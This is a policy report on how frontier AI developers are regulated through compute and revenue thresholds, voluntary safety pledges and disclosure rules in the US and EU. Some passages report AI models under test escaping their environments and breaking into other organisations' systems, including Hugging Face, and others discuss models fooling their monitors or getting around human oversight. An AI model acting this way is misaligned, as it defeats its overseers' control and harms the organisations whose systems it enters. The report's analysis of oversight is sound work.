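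When one company adapts another's model, the laws differ on whose compute counts. California's definition covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, so a start-up that uses little compute to adapt a frontier model does not become a frontier developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model, that threshold would be 8 × 10^24 operations.

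### What Anthropic's figures mean for each law

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have mostly had to guess which models pass the thresholds. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

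There may be exceptions. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

The statement probably changes little in Europe. A Claude model that used 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the American threshold, would still have used double the European threshold. Kaplan did not say how many models, if any, used less than 10^25. The Commission could designate a model below that level if it proved capable enough, and the lighter duties would apply even without designation.

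The effect in the American states is larger, because some of their duties depend on the model and others on the company:

| Law | A Claude model under 10^26 operations | Anthropic as a company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Heavier duties apply above 10^25 or after designation | No separate test of the company |
| The three state laws | It is not a frontier model, so it needs no transparency report or incident report | Company-wide duties apply if any one of its models passes 10^26 |
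| Executive Order 14110, had it survived | No duty to report test results on it | Duty to report on any model above the threshold |

Anthropic's revenue is far above 500 million dollars, so a single model trained with more than 10^26 operations makes it a large frontier developer. It must then have a safety framework and, in Illinois, hire auditors from 2028. But the framework has to cover only its frontier models. The Illinois text also defines a catastrophic risk as one from a frontier model, so the risk of a smaller model helping someone cause a billion dollars of damage would not count. Under the same text, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models.

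Anthropic could therefore release one of the world's most capable models without the states requiring a transparency report on it. A company could still include its smaller models voluntarily. But if none of Anthropic's models had ever passed 10^26 training operations, and it were not training one that would, even the company-wide duties would not apply to it.

### The debate over compute

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, lists useful criteria for defining which developers the law covers: developers should be able to tell before training whether they will be covered, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two. Developers have to plan and pay for computing in advance, so they know roughly how much they will use before the model exists. They can't know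 in advance whether the model will cross a threshold based on dangerous abilities.

Compute is also linked to risk, because models trained by similar methods generally become more capable with more of it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

A regulator that wants to check compliance needs the developer's records, because public estimates of computing can be wrong by enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models had typically been too high. Vladimir_Nesov, for example, had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 models, but now thinks that several of them probably used less than 10^26.

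Carpenter and Ezell worried that more efficient training would undermine a fixed threshold. That worry now looks well founded, because Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If new methods make training three times as efficient, a model that used to take 3 × 10^26 operations to train takes only 10^26, and the state laws no longer cover new models like it. Developers can also do less of the work in a model's own training, either by training it on the answers of a larger model, a method called distillation, or by letting it reason for longer when it is in use, which adds nothing to its training compute.

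Training budgets keep rising, so more models will pass the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 in 2026, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These numbers may be too high if they rely on the kind of estimates that Kaplan corrected. A fixed threshold can also miss an efficient model at the frontier while covering an inefficient one far behind it.

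The LessWrong thread also raised a problem for international agreements. Several proposals would have governments monitor the large computing clusters that frontier training needs, and backslashN called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for these proposals because smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough. Vladimir_Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities take, and that the newest models may need more than 10^26.

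All this is a reason to update the threshold regularly. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which was vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition by regulation every year from 2027. An early version of SB 53, the law that California passed instead, would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. A California Assembly analysis says legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports a limited scope but warns that the law's value depends on keeping the definition of "frontier" current.

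Lowering the state threshold to 10^25 would probably bring many of the Claude models that Kaplan described back under the rules. It would also cover more developers and more models that are no longer remarkable. A low threshold is less of a problem in the EU because the Commission can exempt a model that exceeds it but should not be covered.

### What revenue adds

The revenue test was a late addition to SB 53. A California Assembly committee proposed a threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law raised it to $500 million. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts and roughly indicates whether the company can afford lawyers, testers and auditors.

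A developer's income is a much weaker measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars from investors before it had a product to sell. Such a company can afford a frontier training run and still escape most of the state duties. The test also uses the previous year's income, so a company that grows very quickly can spend months in the lighter category. For these cases, spending on AI research would be a better measure than income.

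The state laws use revenue only to reduce the duties of smaller companies, so a company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties as a frontier developer if all its models are trained with just under 10^26 operations. A law could instead cover every company that spends enough on AI development, along with all its general-purpose models. That would close the gap shown by Kaplan's figures, but it would also require paperwork for many harmless models unless the law let companies exclude them.

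### Why not measure capability directly?

Capability seems the natural test, because governments worry about what a model can do. Developers already use it in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says they specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to build a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for this by having novices work through a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without it, and comparing how often each group succeeds. A capability threshold could cover models that a compute threshold misses, such as efficient models, distilled models and specialised biological tools.

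Capability test results come late and may be wrong. A developer cannot run the novice experiment until the model exists, so a law that relied on it could not easily impose duties during training. Somebody also has to choose the tests and decide what counts as a dangerous score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role policymakers expected them to play.

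Pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, is available earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use it, along with other measurements, to set common limits on their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that the measure is easy to game and does not capture anything a model learns through reinforcement learning. A limit based on it would give developers a reason to do more of their training through reinforcement learning.

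Legislators have mostly combined the approaches. The state laws use compute and revenue to decide which developers must look for dangerous abilities, then require large developers to set capability thresholds in their own frameworks. This spares small companies from expensive tests and lets developers know early whether the rules cover them. But a company below the compute threshold does not have to run the tests that might show that its model is dangerous. The EU's power to designate individual models is the best existing remedy, provided the Commission learns about the model in time.

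### Open-weight and foreign developers

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a developer from the state laws. Under the Illinois text, making a model available for "use, modification, copying" counts as deployment, which covers a public download. The EU excuses open-source developers from some of the lighter duties unless the model carries systemic risk. The rules leave a gap after publication, because thousands of people can adapt the model and few of them will use enough computing to become covered developers themselves.

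The rules apply regardless of where a developer has its headquarters. Crowell & Moring reads the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, and the EU rules apply to any company that places a model on the European market. The EU also requires most foreign developers to appoint a representative there, which gives officials someone to contact. The American states have less power to enforce their laws against a company with no office or assets in the country, particularly if it only publishes weights for others to download. The Illinois law limits its definition of a "person" to non-governmental bodies, so it would not cover a laboratory run directly by a foreign government.

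## Voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires and that no authority can directly punish a company for breaking. It applies only to companies that sign it, but it can cover developers outside a law's definition, which can exclude some of the most capable models. For example, a developer could sign even if it is on another continent or trained its model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

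Voluntary commitments take three forms, which differ mainly in who can change the text. The first is a company's own policy, which it can rewrite whenever it likes. Safety frameworks started this way, at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023. The second is a joint pledge, in which several companies accept one text that each can abandon but none can alter alone. The newest example is the Dumfries House Principles, whose signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the ten principles after King Charles III hosted a meeting in Scotland. The third is a pledge to a government, whose officials can later ask whether the company did what it promised.

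The forms overlap. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, for example, companies promised governments that they would each write a policy of their own.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

Seven companies made the first major pledge to a government: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI never signed. The companies promised to:

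1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks
2. share information about risks with governments and with each other
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images
6. publish what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests
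7. study harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models beyond the existing frontier, so a company slightly behind the leaders could launch a new model that none of the promises covered. The September version corrected this by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Much of the rest was vague. Under the seventh promise, companies "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, without saying how much would be enough. The White House also did not set up a way to check progress. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025 but not the pledges, so they formally still stand.

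### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

At Seoul, companies promised to name a level of risk they would not accept, a promise missing from the White House text. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main steps and counts the signatories. Under the commitments, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and explains what it will do if a model reaches them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

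The 16 original signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. But as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) points out, the Chinese government declined to sign the declaration that other governments made at the same summit. Four more companies joined later, including Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. DeepSeek did not join, but 17 Chinese developers made similar promises in China in 2024, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

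The promise to stop is the strongest in any of the four agreements, but each company sets its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them and judges whether its safeguards suffice. Two companies could therefore keep the promise while accepting very different risks. Outsiders could easily check only one requirement, that companies publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

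### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities began with Meta, one of its signatories. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, according to reports by Semafor and Politico cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. About a week after the dinner, Trump signed the commitment with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the text, but their companies did not sign.

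A series of accidents strongly influenced the timing. Three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed that models being tested had got out of their test environments or entered other organisations' systems. The text therefore includes a promise to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four points in detail. None of the points had a date at first, but on 3 December 2026 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on several dates.

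| Point | What the companies promised in September | What they agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
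| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from everyone above and see that problems get fixed | "Aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

Alignment here means whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. The December statement lists SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI.

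The dates make it possible to identify a company that has done nothing, which was hard in September, but they are less useful for judging what a company has done. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also hire them a month before the minimum standards must be in place, and each company writes its own standards. The controls will monitor alignment "around critical areas", according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but the parties have not yet fully defined these areas. None of the four points commits a company to publish its auditor's findings or to hold back a model that fails.

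The companies added that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. People at the lunch understood this differently. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, both called the accord only a start.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

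On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Unlike the Joint Commitment, it contains promises by governments as well as companies. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), consists of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, ten companies and four civil society groups. The declaration remained open to others. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer listed Sakana AI, a Japanese developer.

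The remaining companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The companies accepted some obligations more fully than others, as the verbs in the text show. They "commit" to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training and internal use. Including internal use matters because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had not been released. But the shutdown promise applies only to operations "within their control", which excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded, and several signatories publish their weights. The developers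 only "acknowledge" the risk that people will strip safeguards out of such copies. They "recognize the importance" of constant monitoring and of protecting researchers who raise concerns internally.

The commitment on outside evaluation is the most heavily qualified. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that allows little outside testing today could say it has kept its word without allowing more. In firmer language, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, but this adds little in a country that has no such standards. They did not agree on a common limit for risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth.

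The lists of signatories show how uneven coverage becomes when companies can choose:

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
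| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes, later | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four texts, so a government cannot use the texts to set a minimum for the whole industry. Refusing to sign does not prove that a company is careless, since Microsoft and Amazon had made similar promises before.

### How well companies have kept their word

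The best evidence concerns the oldest pledge, made to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and two colleagues, breaks the pledge's eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model. The team searched the public documents of all 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. Two members of the team separately answered every question for each company. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with the whole team.

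The average company met 53 percent of the criteria. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 (83 percent), followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, Google at 77 percent and Microsoft at 73 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, met 13 percent.

Results varied even more from one promise to another. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also advertises the models. They averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. (The paper's results section has 22.9 percent instead, but the company scores there fit the lower figure.) Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

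High scores can also overstate what companies have done. The commitment to mark AI-made sound and images had the highest average score, 92 percent, partly because half the companies make no models that produce either and so passed automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

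A zero, however, does not prove that a company broke its word. Only the sixth promise, on public reporting, committed companies to publishing anything, and a careful company may keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed something on every question about weight security, so the others could probably say more. The study also cannot show that the pledges caused the good behaviour, since a company might have tested its models anyway.

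One pattern in the scores suggests that many would have. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent, but six of the first seven are the forum's members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the September average. The leading developers had large safety teams, a shared industry body and considerable public attention, and these probably mattered more than when they signed.

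The simplest promise in the Seoul commitments was to publish a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that 12 of the 20 signatories had done so by late 2025, nine months after the deadline. The other eight included all three Chinese companies. Some companies that did publish were late. xAI released a draft in February 2025, said a revised version would follow within three months, and finished it in August.

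*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores were low, though the paper acknowledges that this may be natural for a young field compared with industries that have managed risk for decades. Its more serious criticism is that the frameworks' wording is often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its promise.

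That vagueness makes accusations hard to settle. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing details of the safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and no one had the authority to decide who was right.

### Why a company might keep a promise

A company can have good reasons to keep a promise that no court will enforce. Its staff may believe in it, and many safety researchers would leave an employer that openly abandoned its principles. Beyond conviction, a simple calculation helps. A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if

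p × L > G

where *p* is the chance that outsiders discover a breach, *L* is what the company would then lose and *G* is what it gains by breaking the promise. Suppose that skipping a month of safety tests is worth $100 million and outsiders have a 20 percent chance of finding out. The loss would have to exceed $500 million to deter the company. If an auditor raised the chance of discovery to 80 percent, a loss of $125 million would be enough.

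The loss can have several sources. The most obvious is damage to reputation, because businesses that build on a model want a supplier they can trust. But customers can react only to what they see, which may help explain why companies did well at describing their models but badly on security. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did to keep each promise and what they would not have done otherwise.

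A government agency that buys an AI system can make the developer's voluntary safety policy binding by writing it into the contract, so that a breach costs the company money. Agencies can also use their buying power to weaken safety commitments. In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to give up its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

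The threat of legislation gives a whole industry a reason to behave, since a scandal could bring rules that every company dislikes. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) explicitly tied the pledges to legislation, describing them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". The threat is weaker when legislators are unlikely to act. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Johnson said in September 2026 that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" his chamber's earlier proposals, as Duball reports. A pledge can also reduce the pressure for a law if politicians come to think the problem is solved, as Sacks seemed to.

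The law can also enforce voluntary promises indirectly. A company that advertises a safety pledge and ignores it may be deceiving its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission can investigate deceptive practices. A company that sells shares has a similar duty not to mislead investors. These rules give lawyers a reason to prefer promises that are hard to break. For example, a company that says it will "aim" to hold a board meeting by 31 January has not deceived anyone if the meeting takes place in March.

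### How companies have loosened their own policies

Wang and colleagues list ways voluntary measures fail: companies can stay out, sign and do nothing, do only part of what they promised, or act in ways that nobody can verify. A company's own policy has a further weakness, because the company can revise it to avoid a violation.

OpenAI did not keep one early promise. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. The team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Former staff told *Fortune* that the team never got its share of the computing power.

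More often, companies have rewritten their policies openly. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Two months later, OpenAI revised its safety framework. Besides adding the exception for competitors' risky releases, it stopped tracking mass persuasion as a risk under the framework and said it would handle that risk through its rules for users. In May 2025, days before launching a model that needed stricter protection against theft, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders that this protection had to guard against.

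Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its first policy, from 2023, had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The new version dropped the promise to pause even if other developers did not. Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to stop while competitors went ahead. In return, the company promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

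Some of these changes can reasonably be defended, because the science has moved quickly and a rule written in 2023 may require a useless test in 2026. However, a promise to stop is valuable mainly because it applies when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when a company that can edit the promise has most reason to do so. A joint pledge could in principle answer Kaplan's objection by binding all competitors at once, but the Joint Commitment contains no promise to stop, and the Seoul commitments leave the decision to each company.

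### From pledge to law

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue first that they can be made quickly. The Joint Commitment was signed about a week after it was discussed at a dinner, while the EU took more than five years to get from its first draft of the AI Act to enforceable duties for model developers. They argue that when models begin breaking into other companies' systems during tests, even an imperfect promise to hire an auditor within three months has some value.

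Voluntary commitments also let companies try different ways of meeting the same goal and concentrate on safety rather than on minimising legal risk, an advantage that Wang and colleagues acknowledge too. A company can apply the same pledge in countries whose laws differ. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

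The defenders' best evidence is the history of the safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first ones on their own initiative. The Seoul commitments then drew on those documents and extended the idea to companies that had none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites frameworks from Amazon, the Korean firm Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, all published after the summit. By the end of 2024, the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice for model developers included a commitment to adopt a framework, follow it and give it to the AI Office. California, New York and Illinois later made frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers. Because a dozen companies had already produced frameworks, it was difficult for the industry to claim that the task was impossible.

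Not every pledge becomes law. The White House commitments to secure model weights and reward people who find flaws were just as public, but Congress has not enacted any of the eight White House commitments. The framework may have become law because it left so much to the companies, in which case the law has the same weaknesses. A judge may be unable to tell whether a company has kept a commitment in the cases where Stelling and colleagues could not.

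## Disclosure to the public and to the government

California requires developers to have safety frameworks but lets them decide most of the content, so it relies on disclosure to reveal which frameworks are weak. A developer may have to publish information or give it confidentially to an authority. Publication lets customers, researchers and journalists check a company's claims, but the company will leave out anything that would help a rival or an attacker. An authority can receive those details, although outsiders then cannot tell whether officials understood or acted on them.

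| Rules | What developers publish | What they give to an authority in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new frontier model | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Nothing | Training plans, details of who holds the weights, results of safety tests |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary of the training data and, in some cases, summaries of the framework and model reports | Notice of passing the compute threshold, technical documentation, the full framework and model reports |

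### From the California working group to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts for another approach. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who headed the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The precedents they studied included the tobacco industry, whose companies publicly denied harms they knew about from their own research.

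*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a later Carnegie report on putting the law into practice, explains the reasoning through an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Disclosure lets them act early while they learn. Developers have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The report's authors know the subject well, but not all of them are disinterested. Cuéllar, who contributed, now works at Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.

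State Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, put the group's recommendations into a bill already before the legislature. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the change on 9 July 2025. Legislators later narrowed the bill. According to the California Assembly analysis, they simplified the disclosure duties, limited the safety framework to large developers and folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". They also excluded some risks, such as a model giving out information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

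### What California requires developers to publish

Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework on their websites. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten tasks:

1. drawing on national and international standards and accepted industry practice
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
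3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
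9. making sure that the company carries out all these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Lawmakers fixed the topics on the list but put few limits on the answers. They did not set a danger threshold, prescribe a test or say how strong a safeguard must be. The word "approaches" even allows a company to write that it rarely uses outside evaluators.

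A transparency report covers a particular model, and the developer must publish it no later than the model's release. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would appear in an ordinary product announcement. The more useful requirements apply only to large developers, which must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. They can include all this in a system card, the longer technical document that leading companies already publish with a new model.

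As in Illinois, release means giving outsiders access to the model, so a company can use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a transparency report on it. Sharing the model with an outside laboratory mainly for testing does not require a report either.

A developer may remove information from its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. No official has to approve the redactions beforehand. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. For example, it could report that a model gave worrying help in a biology test but withhold the questions and answers.

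SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework as well as publish it. A developer that ignored its framework used to risk embarrassment, but in California it now breaks the law and can be fined. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

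The company may still change the framework, which it must review at least once a year. After a "material modification", which the law does not define, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The rule does not require publication before the change takes effect, so a company could apparently loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. However, the company would have to publish its transparency report with the model, and a careful reader might notice from it that the company had skipped a step.

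New York and Illinois kept this basic design. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's main addition is an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Illinois adds audits from 2028, in which independent auditors will check whether a company follows its framework.

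### The federal reports that ended in 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied entirely on confidential reports. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Act lets the government demand information from companies when it studies whether American industry can meet defence needs, and it protects business secrets that officials collect this way.

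The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", its term for highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten national security. Developers had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report those too. But *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the order did not specify precisely what the reports must contain or what form they should take.

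In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a rule to fill in these details. Every quarter, a company would tell the bureau whether it had trained a model above 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send it questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. Under this rule, a developer that decided in March to start a large training run in July would have had to report it in April, before the model existed. That is more notice than a government gets from a safety framework or a transparency report.

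President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule became final. Some critics had also objected that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies in an emergency, not to routinely supervise software companies. A president can issue or cancel an executive order quickly, and Congress never passed a separate statute for the reporting scheme. California's law did not replace the scheme, because it does not require developers to announce a training run in advance.

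### Internal models and the reports to states

California requires large developers to give the state some confidential information about models that the public cannot use. They must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs the office in writing of "another reasonable schedule". The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must let only staff who need the information see them. New York's law also requires periodic private reports.

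These reports matter because developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. A model that writes training code or produces training data could plant a flaw in its successor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 does not specify what developers should reveal about internal use. The duty also covers only the assessments a company makes, so a company that assesses little has little to summarise.

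Charnock and colleagues propose questions that would make the summaries more informative. Do the models usually work without human direction for seconds, hours or days? What share of the changes to the training system does a human expert review? Has the company tested whether a model can fool the programs that monitor it? How many employees have access? If companies answered the same questions every quarter, an official could see, for example, that human review had fallen from most changes to a few. The answers would also be easier to compare between companies than general statements about responsible use.

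Some of this information is sensitive. The share of computing devoted to internal models could reveal a company's plans to rivals, and a detailed account of its monitoring could help a thief or a misbehaving model evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They concede that confidentiality cannot protect a company from a regulator that objects to what it reads, but argue that the company benefits from finding such problems before they grow.

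Even good quarterly summaries might not have given California useful warning of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report on the two models involved because they were unreleased, and a summary could have arrived weeks after the event. To act on what it learns about internal models, a state would need faster reporting or staff who can ask questions between reports.

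### What developers tell the EU AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, receives more information than any American authority. Besides the two-week notice required for models that pass the compute threshold, every developer covered by the Act must keep technical documentation on how it built and tested its model and provide it on request. Developers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can do, and publish a summary of the training content using a Commission template. Open-source developers must publish this summary even where the Act exempts them from the documentation requirement.

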